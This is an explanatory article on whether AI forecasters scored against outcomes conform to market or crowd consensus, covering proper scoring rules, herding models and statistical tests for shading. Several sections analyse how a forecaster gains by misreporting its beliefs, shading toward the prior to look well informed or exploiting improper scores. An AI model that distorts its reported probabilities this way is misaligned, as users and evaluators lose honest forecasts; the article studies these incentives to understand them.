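# Conformity to consensus in AI forecasts scored against later outcomes

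## Forecasts, accuracy scores and the consensus

An AI forecaster is a system, usually a large language model with search tools, that estimates the probability of a future event. Suppose someone asks such a system whether a parliament will pass a budget bill by 31 March. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens. The contract for this bill costs 30 cents, which people read as a 30% probability. The system searches the news and answers 40%. On 31 March, a program scores the system's answer against whether the bill passed.

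Developers train AI forecasters on scores of this kind, and both developers and customers use the scores to choose between systems. The effect on the 40% forecast is not obvious. The system might keep it, move back toward the public 30%, or jump to 55%. Economists studied the same problem in human forecasters well before language models could make forecasts, and much of the theory comes from their work.

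### Scoring a probability

A question resolves when its outcome becomes known. To make this possible, the question's writer has to set a date and a rule for what counts as "yes". Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, include both in their definition of a forecasting task, which also limits the forecaster to information available before the forecast.

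Scorers measure how far a probability forecast is from the outcome, which they code as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, because a forecast of 40% is never simply right or wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference. A 40% forecast that a bill will pass scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it passes and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it fails. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which gives −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if the bill passes and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if it fails. Lower is better for both scores, though some authors flip the sign. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the public tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

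| Stated probability | Brier, bill passes | Brier, bill fails | Log, bill passes | Log, bill fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

The two scores diverge in the bottom row because the Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic score grows without limit as a forecaster assigns less probability to an event that then happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) therefore suggests the Brier score for settings where overconfidence is less dangerous.

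### Strictly proper scores

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier was looking for this property in 1950, when he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

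For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Write p for the probability the forecaster believes and q for the one it reports. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects the event's uncertainty, and no choice of q changes it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes the expected score. A forecaster that believes the probability is 40% has an expected score of 0.24 if it reports 40%, and 0.25 if it reports 30% or 50%. Honesty is also the only best report under the logarithmic score, because the derivative of its expected value with respect to q is zero only at q = p.

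Some natural-looking scores reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Under absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes an event is 40% likely expects an error of 0.48 from saying so and only 0.40 from saying 0%. A reward equal to the probability placed on the actual outcome has the same defect, and *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, lists this linear score among the improper rules still in common use. A score that only checks which side of 50% the forecast fell on has a different weakness. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because no report scores better than an honest one, but every other number on the same side scores just as well. A forecaster who believes 40% therefore has no reason to report that rather than copy a forecast of 30%.

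### Prior and signal

The system's 40% combines what everyone knew with something it found out for itself. Before it searches, its best starting point is the market's 30%, which is also what the person judging its work believes. Economists call this shared starting belief the prior. The search then turns up a signal, which is a piece of noisy evidence. In this case, the finance committee has booked a room for a final vote. Suppose that such bookings come before 70% of the bills that pass on time and 45% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 bills like this one, 300 pass on time, 210 of them after a booking, and 700 don't, 315 of them after a booking. So 210 of the 525 bills with a booking pass on time, which is 40%. Bayes' rule is the formula for this calculation, and the result is the honest forecast.

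The counting assumes that the traders do not yet know about the room booking. If they do, the price already reflects it, and a forecaster who adds it has used the same evidence twice.

### Kinds of consensus and why they are accurate

A consensus is a publicly known forecast for a question. AI forecasters most often encounter it as a market price. Anyone with good reason to think the price is too low can buy, which pushes it up, so the price comes to reflect information from many people who never speak to one another.

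Such prices have a good record. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the abstract of a study of about one million resolved contracts and questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve domains and horizons from hours to years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, a property called calibration. An earlier preprint of the study, *The knowability of the future*, adds that forecasts are calibrated early on, while information is still scarce. However, Belizovsky (2026), in *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports for the Hebrew science site Hayadan that the forecasts were too high on military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low on elections.

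A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, though. If 30% of budget bills pass on time, a forecaster who gives every bill a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the bills that are likely to pass on time from the rest. Someone with relevant information can therefore still forecast much better than a well-calibrated market price.

The second common kind of consensus is the median or average of a crowd. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* attributes the accuracy of its crowd forecasts to the many perspectives they combine and to individual biases that offset each other. If n people make unbiased estimates whose errors each have variance s² and pairwise correlation r, the error of their average has variance s²(r + (1 − r)/n). If 25 people are each typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by 2 points when their errors are independent.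 When the errors have a correlation of one half, the average is typically off by about 7 points, and adding more people barely helps. A crowd whose members rely on each other's estimates is closer to the second case.

The accuracy of a pooled forecast depends on the quality of the forecasters as well as their number, and the evidence on how to balance the two is mixed. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a Metaculus analysis in which an ensemble of all forecasters consistently beat ensembles of only the best 5, 10 or 30. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for bots in a Metaculus tournament between AI systems and professional forecasters. The ten best bots, pooled as a team, finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind. The added bots were weaker and presumably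 shared many of the same errors.

The usual consensus in finance and macroeconomics is the average of professional analysts' forecasts. It works the same way, except that the analysts estimate a quantity, such as next quarter's earnings or next year's inflation, instead of a probability. Their errors partly cancel, but r stays well above zero because they read much of the same public data. Squared error plays the same role for these estimates as the Brier score does for probabilities, because a forecaster minimises its expected squared error by reporting the mean of its probability distribution for the quantity.

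### How a language model forecasts

In the simplest setup, a developer gives the model a question, with its date and resolution rule, and asks for a probability straight away. A "scratchpad" prompt has the model reason in writing first. Because a model's training data ends at some date, many systems add retrieval, in which a model writes search queries for a news service, filters the articles for relevance and summarises them for the prompt. Stronger systems add more steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes the pipeline of the company Cassi AI, which breaks the question into sub-questions, searches on each, keeps recent and relevant results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model read their reasoning and produce a final forecast. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *The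 AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that such scaffolding puts a forecaster about nine months ahead of the bare model, and reports that several people in the field said this was too low.

Much of the evidence on how these systems treat a consensus comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024. Its questions cover only events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the design after its October 2025 overhaul. Every two weeks the organisers issue 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as economic statistics, share prices or counts of protests and riots; one asked whether a 30-year inflation expectation would be higher a year later.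 The other half are market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, which the organisers take from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

On market questions, the market price serves as a consensus forecast, and some forecasters see it. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get no price. On the Tournament leaderboard, which also allows search tools and special training, the organisers' own prompts include the market price from the day they drew up the questions, usually ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that the human forecasters had the price too. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.084 for the price in the prompts and 0.077 for the price on the due date, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The prices' scores are low partly because many of the questions are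 easy, with about half priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Withholding the price is less of a safeguard than it was because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, a model with web search could find the market itself.

The benchmark's scoring has used the consensus in two ways, with quite different consequences. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored a forecast on an open market question by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before, then replaced the crowd forecast with the real outcome once it was known. They chose this method because crowd forecasts approach the truth as the resolution date nears. While a question stayed open, however, the rule rewarded forecasters for predicting the crowd forecast.

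The current ranking adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's own Brier score on each question. The subtracted amount depends on the price and the outcome, not on the forecaster's report, and Waghmare and Ziegel show that adding such a term does not change which forecast is best to report.

The leaderboard then converts the average into a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier) × 100, on which constant answers of 50% earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the index strictly proper because it improves whenever the Brier score does. That property keeps finished scores in the same order, but it does not guarantee that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, because, as a commenter on the post observed, the index reduces to absolute error for a single question. Over hundreds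 of questions the problem nearly disappears, because one answer moves the average so little that the square root is almost linear over that change.

### Three uses of later accuracy

Strict properness is a promise about expected scores. How much it is worth depends on what somebody does with the score afterwards.

A developer can use an accuracy score as a reward in training. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer against the outcome, and the training algorithm changes the model so that better-scoring answers become more likely. Waiting for real events would make this slow. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a proper test on future questions takes months or years, so developers often use questions that have already resolved. In training, the size of every score matters, and a small gain on a thousand questions is worth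 having.

Developers also use scores to choose which forecaster to keep. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*, FutureSearch says it did most of its development on resolved questions but treats public leaderboards as the authoritative test, and it reports ranking first among 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament. A contestant who gains from first place and little from tenth cares most about the chance of winning, and strict properness does not guarantee that honest forecasts maximize that chance. The choice of score can also change the winner, since Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

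Finally, a client or employer may judge a forecaster's ability by past accuracy, and the forecaster's reward is then that person's opinion of them. Past accuracy is often weak evidence of ability. In Wilson's tournament, the professionals' lead over the ten best bots had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. Someone judging ability from such results may well rely on other clues, including how far each forecast was from the market's.

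## Honest agreement, shading and copying

An AI forecaster that answers 31% when the market price is 30% may be conforming, or it may have researched the question thoroughly and found little reason to disagree with the market. The forecast is the same in both cases, so any claim about conformity needs a definition of what the forecaster should have reported.

### Four reports from the same evidence

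Suppose everyone expects an economy to grow by 2% next year. One forecaster has studied freight volumes and tax receipts, and that evidence on its own points to 4%. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, model this situation with normal distributions. The prior for growth has mean μ and precision ν, where precision is one divided by the variance. The signal s is the true growth rate plus noise of precision τ. Bayes' rule gives the honest forecast as a weighted average:

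(νμ + τs) / (ν + τ).

The more precise source gets more weight. If the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 3%.

Any report can be written as (1 − k) × 2% + k × 4%, where k is the weight on the signal. The honest weight, h, is one half. A forecaster who reports 2.5% gives the signal a weight of one quarter and is shading, which means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than the honest forecast is. One who reports 2% gives the signal no weight and is copying. One who reports 3.5% gives it a weight of three quarters and is exaggerating, which means reporting a forecast further from the consensus than the honest one is. Economists usually call shading "herding" and exaggeration "anti-herding".

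For the budget bill, the price is 30% and the honest forecast is 40%. A report of 35% would be shading, 30% would be copying, and 45% would be exaggeration. Someone who started from even odds would forecast 61% after learning of the booking, so the honest forecast again lies between the consensus and what the signal suggests alone.

These definitions depend on the honest forecast, which is sometimes the consensus itself. In *A Note on Prediction Markets*, Dawid and Mortera (2018) prove that when people who start with the same beliefs announce their probabilities in turn, an onlooker with no private information should adopt the latest one. This is because the last person to speak had already taken the earlier announcements into account. A system whose search finds nothing new is therefore being honest when it repeats the market price.

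### Why clustering proves little

Honest forecasts lie closer to the consensus than the signals behind them. In the growth example, the signal is two points from the consensus and the honest forecast is one point away. Honest forecasts move toward the consensus whatever the signal, because the honest weight on the signal is always below one.

The effect on a group is large. Suppose the prior and the noise each have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and many forecasters receive independent signals about the same year. Their signals scatter around the true growth rate with a standard deviation of 1 point, but their honest forecasts scatter by only 0.5 points, while each forecast typically misses the outcome by 0.7 points. The forecasts cluster more tightly around their own average than around the outcome, even though no forecaster is shading.

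Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, drew the opposite conclusion from company earnings forecasts made between 1987 and 2004. The typical error was three to ten times the spread between analysts' forecasts. They argued that honest analysts would disagree about as much as they erred, so only imitation could explain the gap. Marinovic and colleagues reply that weak signals can produce it without imitation. In their model, the ratio of error to spread among honest forecasters is 1/√h, where h is the weight a forecaster's signal deserves. A ratio of 3 implies a weight of 11%, which is believable for company earnings. A ratio of 10 implies a weight of 1%, which is harder to accept, although a shock after everyone has forecast would also raise the errors without widening the spread.

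Distance from the consensus is just as unreliable for judging one forecaster, because it depends on both skill and strategy, as Chen and Jiang (2005) show in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*. A forecaster with signals as good as those in the growth example, who shades toward the consensus by giving them a weight of 40% instead of the 50% they deserve, is typically about 0.57 points from it. Another forecaster, whose signals are three times as noisy, exaggerates them by giving them a weight of 15% when they deserve 10%, but is typically closer to the consensus, at 0.47 points.

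Language models with similar training can also cluster because they make the same mistakes, even if none of them adjusts its forecast to match another's. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studies simulated traders that run mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and traces their correlated errors to preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model toward answers people prefer.

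### What copying costs

Under the Brier score, misreporting raises the expected penalty by the squared distance between the report and the honest forecast. Copying the 30% price on the budget bill instead of reporting the honest 40% therefore adds 0.01 per question. Because the distance is squared, small departures add very little. Shading halfway, to 35%, adds only 0.0025, and exaggerating to 45% adds the same amount, so the penalty is no smaller for departures toward the consensus than for equal departures away from it. In the growth example, where the honest forecast is 3%, reports of 2.5% and 3.5% each add 0.25 to the expected squared error, and copying the 2% consensus adds 1.

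The harm copying does to a forecaster's average score is also hard to see in a set of results. The honest forecaster scores better by 0.13 if the bill passes, and the copier scores better by 0.07 if it fails. Bills like this one fail 60% of the time, so the copier gets the better score on most questions but a worse score on average.

The difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.098. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.098/√n, so the expected difference reaches two standard errors only at about 380 questions. In general, the number required is 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the honest forecast and d is the distance between it and the reported forecast. For the forecaster who shades to 35%, that is about 1,500 questions. With the logarithmic score, detecting copying still takes about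 370 questions, because the expected loss from copying is larger, at 0.023, but the scores also vary more. Related questions increase the number required, since ten questions about one election carry much less information than ten about unrelated events.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, does a similar calculation for a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points. That forecaster has a 16% chance of beating a perfectly informed rival over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay also describes a prediction tournament that the mathematics department at York ran for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002, a tenth of the margin that MacKay regards as convincing. The runner-up, the head of department, took every probability from bookmakers' odds and finished ahead of everyone else who tried to out-think the bookmakers.

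Accuracy scoring therefore penalises conformity, but so weakly that almost any other incentive could outweigh the penalty.

### When research costs more than it earns

The calculation so far treats the signal as free, but searching costs money, and a forecaster has to decide whether to search before knowing what will turn up. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) define the information gain as the expected score from getting the signal and reporting honestly, minus the expected score from reporting the prior. For the Brier score, this equals the variance of the honest forecasts that the signal can lead to.

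In the bill example, 525 of 1,000 bills have a room booking, and their honest forecast is 40%. Of the 475 without one, 90 pass on time, so their honest forecast is 19%. The gain from checking is

0.525 × 0.10² + 0.475 × 0.11² ≈ 0.011.

Suppose a client pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each forecast. Checking the bookings earns the forecaster about $1.10 more per bill. If the check costs $2, the forecaster makes more money by skipping it and reporting the market's 30%. That report is honest, because the forecaster has no reason to believe any other figure, but the client has paid for a copy of the market price.

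Strict properness does not prevent this. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that a proper score may pay too little to justify research, and that some proper scores pay much more for it than others. Here the client could solve the problem by doubling the payment, which would make the search worth about $2.20.

Payment can also distort the report. Liu and Saona consider an analyst who believes an event is 75% likely and is paid by the same $100 formula. An honest report pays $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, for an average of $81.25. A report of 50% pays $75 either way, and an analyst who dislikes risk enough will choose that certain $75. Risk aversion therefore pulls reports toward 50%, wherever the consensus is. On the budget bill, it would move a forecaster from 40% toward 45%, away from the market price, and an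 observer could mistake this shift for exaggeration.

### The overshooting test

Researchers rarely know what signal a forecaster had, so they cannot calculate the honest forecast. They look at the forecaster's errors instead. If information the forecaster had at the time, including the consensus, predicts the direction of those errors, the forecaster did not make full use of that information.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, turned this idea into a test for analysts' earnings forecasts. Write F for the forecast, C for the consensus just before it and A for the actual outcome. The test statistic is

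S = ½ [Pr(F > A given F > C) + Pr(F < A given F < C)].

The researcher calculates the share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high and the share of forecasts below it that turn out too low. The statistic, S, is the average of the two shares. An honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, so S is 0.5. Shading forecasts toward the consensus lowers S below 0.5, and exaggerating their distance from it raises S above 0.5.

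In the growth example, with the standard deviations of one point used earlier, a signal of 4% means the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below 3%. A forecast shaded to 2.5% overshoots the outcome only 24% of the time, while one exaggerated to 3.5% overshoots about 76% of the time. Averaged over all possible signals, S is about 0.35 for forecasters who always shade halfway to the consensus and 0.65 for those who exaggerate by the same amount.

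The test cannot detect exact copying, because a forecast equal to the consensus is neither above nor below it. A researcher has to count those forecasts separately.

Averaging the two shares protects the test from common shocks. Suppose an unexpected recession lowers every company's earnings. Forecasts above the consensus might then be too high 70% of the time and forecasts below it too low only 30% of the time, but the two shares still average to 0.5, so S is unchanged. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) explain in *Do German security analysts herd?* that the same cancellation deals with general optimism among analysts and with mismatches between the earnings they forecast and the earnings companies report. When analysts do shade or exaggerate, shocks push S toward 0.5, so the test is more likely to miss a distortion than to give a false positive.

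A test for herding can still give the wrong result. Naujoks and colleagues mention companies whose reported earnings respond to the forecasts, and analysts who stay close to the last published figure and adjust slowly. These analysts would appear to herd even if they never read a colleague's forecast.

### The error regression for probabilities

The overshooting test does not work for yes-or-no events, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 and a probability almost never is. On the budget bills, the honest 40% forecasts are above the price and are too high whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 60% of the time. The honest 19% forecasts are below the price and are too low whenever it does happen, which is 19% of the time. S is therefore about 0.39, which would wrongly suggest shading.

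A regression avoids this problem. For each question, the researcher calculates the error, forecast minus outcome, and the gap, forecast minus consensus. The regression is then

error = a + b × gap + noise.

If forecasts are honest, events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time whatever the market price was, so the average error is zero at every gap and b is zero. Suppose instead that the forecaster reports 35% on bills it would honestly put at 40%. The gap is 5 points and the average error is −5, so b is −1. If it reports 45% on those bills, the gap is 15 points and the average error is +5, so b is one third.

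Chen and Jiang derive the general result for numerical forecasts, b = 1 − h/k, where h is the honest weight on the signal and k is the weight actually used. They define error as forecast minus outcome. Some authors use outcome minus forecast, which reverses the sign of b.

| Behaviour | Growth forecast | Overshooting statistic S | Bill forecast | Regression slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3% | 0.50 | 40% | 0 |
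| Shading | 2.5% | 0.35 | 35% | −1 |
| Copying | 2% | no value | 30% | no value |
| Exaggeration | 3.5% | 0.65 | 45% | +0.33 |

The regression also needs a lot of data. If a forecaster shades halfway on every budget bill, the slope takes about 290 independent bills to reach two standard errors.

According to *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, experts who herd report distributions whose centres are too similar and whose variances are too large. Single-number forecasts can reveal only the similarity of the centres, so forecasts of a full distribution allow an additional test for herding.

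### What the tests can mistake for conformity

Common shocks are a bigger problem for the regression than for the overshooting test. If most forecasts in one quarter lie above the consensus and a surprise then raises every outcome, the regression will show a negative slope even if nobody shaded. Comparing forecasts within the same quarter removes much of the problem.

General underconfidence can also resemble shading. A system that pulls every probability toward 50% will report 70% when the price is 60% and the honest forecast is 80%, which looks like deference to the market. On the budget bill, the same pull toward 50% looks like exaggeration. A researcher can separate underconfidence from shading by using questions with prices on both sides of 50%, and can add the forecast's distance from 50% to the regression as a second variable.

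*Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows that random noise has the opposite effect. Noise moves a forecast away from the consensus without bringing it closer to the outcome, so both tests indicate exaggeration. A language model produces this pattern if it answers 35% on one run and 45% on the next with the same evidence. Forecasters who are overconfident in their own signal also produce it. Marinovic and colleagues add that forecasters may appear to exaggerate when they have only started from different priors.

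The choice of consensus matters as much as the choice of test. Clements finds that if a researcher uses a consensus the forecasters had not yet seen, honest forecasters can produce a slope of 1, a strong false sign of exaggeration. A test that uses a much older consensus may miss real shading toward a newer one. A test of models given ForecastBench's prompts should use the price in those prompts, though a model with web search may have found a later price.

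Researchers should also run the tests on individual forecasts, not on a crowd's average. Suppose growth turns out to be 4%, and a very large group of honest forecasters had independent signals averaging 4%. Each gave half the weight to the 2% prior, so their average forecast is 3%, although pooling their signals would have revealed 4%. The average is too cautious because it counts the shared prior again with every forecast. Marinovic and colleagues show that the average's errors are predictable even when no individual forecaster's errors are.

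Neither test identifies a motive. A slope of −1 is consistent with fear for one's reputation, too little confidence in one's own evidence, or a habit learned in training. Chen and Jiang partly address this by measuring ability separately, as the share of forecasts that fall on the same side of the consensus as the outcome. In the growth example, that share is 75% whether the report is 2.5%, 3% or 3.5%, because changing the weight on a signal doesn't change its direction. Chen and Jiang can then check whether misweighting varies with ability, as it would if forecasters were signalling deliberately, or with past success, as it would if they were overconfident.

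### Does rewarding accuracy lead to conformity?

There is a simple argument that it must. Developers reward accuracy, the consensus is accurate, so forecasters will conform.

Developers and platforms do not always reward accuracy with a strictly proper score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, although it builds on the Brier score, which is. It also found that Metaculus tournaments with cash prizes for the top few places gave people a reason to distort their probabilities. Where the reward is a strictly proper score, it depends on the outcome, and the loss in score from copying calculated above applies.

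The second premise is mostly true, although *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) notes that market prices are known to be too high for long shots and too low for favourites, especially far from the closing date. The study itself finds that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals.

A consensus can also leave out information that its members have. Dawid and Mortera give an example in which two people each see one of two fair coin tosses and have to forecast whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of a match, so each announces 50%, and neither learns anything from the other's announcement. They would stay at 50% forever, even though they could work out the answer by telling each other what they saw.

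When the consensus is accurate, a forecaster should start there and move only as far as its own signal justifies. Across the 1,000 budget bills, a forecaster who does this has an average Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.210 for the price.

The argument does hold for forecasters with poor judgement. Suppose a system misreads the room booking and believes the bill has a 60% chance, when 40% is correct. Its expected score is 0.28, and copying the price would improve that to 0.25. Training on accuracy should teach such a system to rely more on the price. This would not be shading, because it would bring the system closer to both the consensus and the honest forecast.

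The argument predicts shading only if we also assume that forecasters gain something from agreement besides accuracy. They would if, for example, an evaluator took distance from the consensus as a sign of poor information.

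## How the wish to look well informed pulls reports toward the prior

If good forecasters tend to agree with one another, evaluators have a reason to think less of a forecaster who disagrees. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) built an influential model on this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. They wrote about company managers choosing investments, but the same logic applies to anyone who sees a published forecast before giving their own.

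### Sharing the blame

Manager A decides whether to invest in a project, and manager B, after seeing A's decision, decides whether to invest in the same kind of project. Success and failure are equally likely. Each manager receives a private signal, good or bad. Half of all managers are able, and their signals are right 80% of the time, while the other managers' signals are right 50% of the time. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. After both decisions, everyone learns whether such projects succeed, and employers revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

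The model must also assume that two able managers receive the same signal. Moreno de Barreda explains in *Reputational Herding* (2011) that able people see part of a common truth, while the rest see unrelated noise.

A has nobody to imitate and does best by following the signal. Suppose it is bad, so A declines to invest, and B then receives a good signal. The two signals cancel out, which gives B an even chance of being right whether B invests or not. B's reputation depends on more than being right, however. If employers expect B to follow the signal, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that B is able:

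| B's decision | B turns out right | B turns out wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree with A | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Agree with A | 65% | 46% | 56% |

B therefore ignores the good signal and declines as well. Two able managers never disagree, so employers can infer from a disagreement that at least one of them isn't able. Agreeing with A also limits the damage to B's reputation if the decision is wrong. The probability that employers assign to B being able starts at 50% and drops only to 46% after B makes the same mistake as A, but to 13% after B makes a mistake alone. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, calls this a "sharing-the-blame" effect.

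Employers can work this out, so they learn nothing about B from an imitated decision, and B's reputation stays at 50%. The loss is that B's signal never reaches anyone who could use it.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to have correlated signals. Without the correlation, the reputation of the second manager, B, would depend only on being right, and B would be indifferent between agreeing and disagreeing with the first manager, A. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that B is indifferent only because the example starts at exactly even odds. Suppose instead that projects succeed 60% of the time and all signals are independent. A receives a good signal and invests. B receives a bad signal, which cancels A's, so B's estimate of the chance of success returns to 60%. Investing is now more likely to look right,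 so B invests.

That can be a bad decision for the project's owner. If success earns $1 million and failure loses $2 million, the project loses $200,000 on average at those odds. An owner who had seen both signals would have turned it down.

Trueman's *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994) applied similar reasoning to company earnings. In its model, analysts release forecasts closer to prior expectations than their information justifies. They also copy forecasts that other analysts have already announced, and weak analysts are the most tempted to do this because they want to appear more skilled.

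### Shading with nobody to imitate

A forecaster can gain from shading a forecast even with no one else to copy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows this with a model of reputational cheap talk, in which an expert's only reward is the evaluator's belief about the expert's ability. The talk is "cheap" because a report has no direct cost or benefit.

The forecaster receives a signal and issues a report. The outcome then becomes known, and the evaluator uses the report and the outcome to judge the forecaster's talent. More talented forecasters receive signals with smaller errors, but, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, forecasters don't know their own talent.

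Anyone can get close to the outcome by repeating an accurate consensus, so this evaluator tries to infer the signal behind the report to see what the forecaster contributed. A signal close to the outcome is evidence of talent.

Take the growth example again, where a 2% prior and an equally precise signal of 4% give an honest forecast of 3%. An evaluator who expects honesty can reverse the calculation. If the prior has mean μ and precision ν, and the signal has precision τ, a forecast f implies a signal of

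[(τ + ν)f − νμ] / τ,

which in this case is 2f − 2%. From a forecast of 3%, the evaluator correctly infers a signal of 4%.

But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, not 4%, and so expects the inferred signal to be one point too high. The forecaster would look better informed if readers inferred a signal of 3%. Someone who really had that signal would average it with the 2% prior and report 2.5%, so the forecaster reports 2.5% too.

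In general, if h is the honest weight on the signal, the best report to a trusting evaluator uses a weight of h². In the example, the weight falls from one half to one quarter. The distortion is proportionally worse for forecasters with weak signals. An honest weight of 80% falls to 64%, while one of 10% falls to 1%, so the report nearly copies the prior.

The pull toward the consensus has a limit. If the forecaster in the growth example copied the 2% consensus, the evaluator would infer a signal of 2%, one point below the growth the forecaster expects. An honest report would lead the evaluator to infer a signal of 4%, one point above it, so copying would do no more for the forecaster's reputation than honesty.

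Forecasters gain by shading their reports toward the prior because they want to use it to predict the outcome, while the evaluator wants to subtract it from the report. Forecasters have no reason to shade if their signal is perfect or if nobody has any prior information.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) extends the result well beyond normal distributions. When signals vary continuously and carry information about ability, experts almost never report with full honesty. In the paper's main examples, they shift their reports toward what people already expect, because they fear that an extreme prediction will look like noise. One exception is a signal that is either exactly right or worthless, such as a leaked growth figure that might be fake. A forecaster who has seen a leaked figure of 4% gains nothing by moving to 3%, because only 4% has a real chance of matching the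 outcome exactly.

### Lopsided questions

On yes-or-no questions, the incentive can make an expert's report completely uninformative. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing and an expert has a clue that points the right way 65% of the time. A favourable clue raises the probability to 44%, so the bill is still more likely to fail. An expert who wants to look right will therefore claim that the clue was unfavourable, whichever way it pointed.

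In this simple model, an expert whose clues are right with probability a reports them honestly only if the prior lies between 1 − a and a. For a clue that is right 65% of the time, the range is 35% to 65%. Outside that range, changing the words or numbers used in reports does not make them honest, because an expert whose clue contradicts the prior will give whatever report the evaluator associates with a clue that agrees with it.

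On a question priced at 5%, the clue would have to be right at least 95% of the time. About half of the ForecastBench market questions described earlier are priced at least that close to 0% or 100%.

### When the evaluator expects shading

An evaluator who knows that forecasters shade their reports will also reverse the shading, and so infer a signal of 4% from a report of 2.5%. To seem to have had a signal of 3%, the forecaster must now report 2.25%. If the evaluator expects that too, the report moves to 2.125%, and so on toward 2%. No rule that gives each signal its own report can last, because the evaluator can decode it, and the forecaster will then prefer the report for a different signal.

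A vaguer kind of report can last. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, with only two possible reports: the forecaster's signal was above the prior mean, or it was below. If forecasters express each report as the best estimate it supports, the growth example allows only 2.56% and 1.44%.

A forecaster with a signal of 4% and another with a signal of 2.1% both report 2.56%. Their honest forecasts would be 3% and 2.05%, so one report is too low and the other too high. These discrepancies average out across all signals, so the reports are coarse but not biased toward the prior, and the error regression described earlier would give a slope of zero. A researcher could easily take that slope as evidence of honesty.

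The lost detail is costly all the same. In the growth example, the expected squared errors are:

| Report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The 2% consensus | 1.00 |
| Two-report equilibrium | 0.68 |
| Shading to a trusting evaluator | 0.63 |
| Honest forecast | 0.50 |

A trusting evaluator gets more accurate forecasts than a fully rational one, although the trusting evaluator also ends up with mistaken beliefs about talent.

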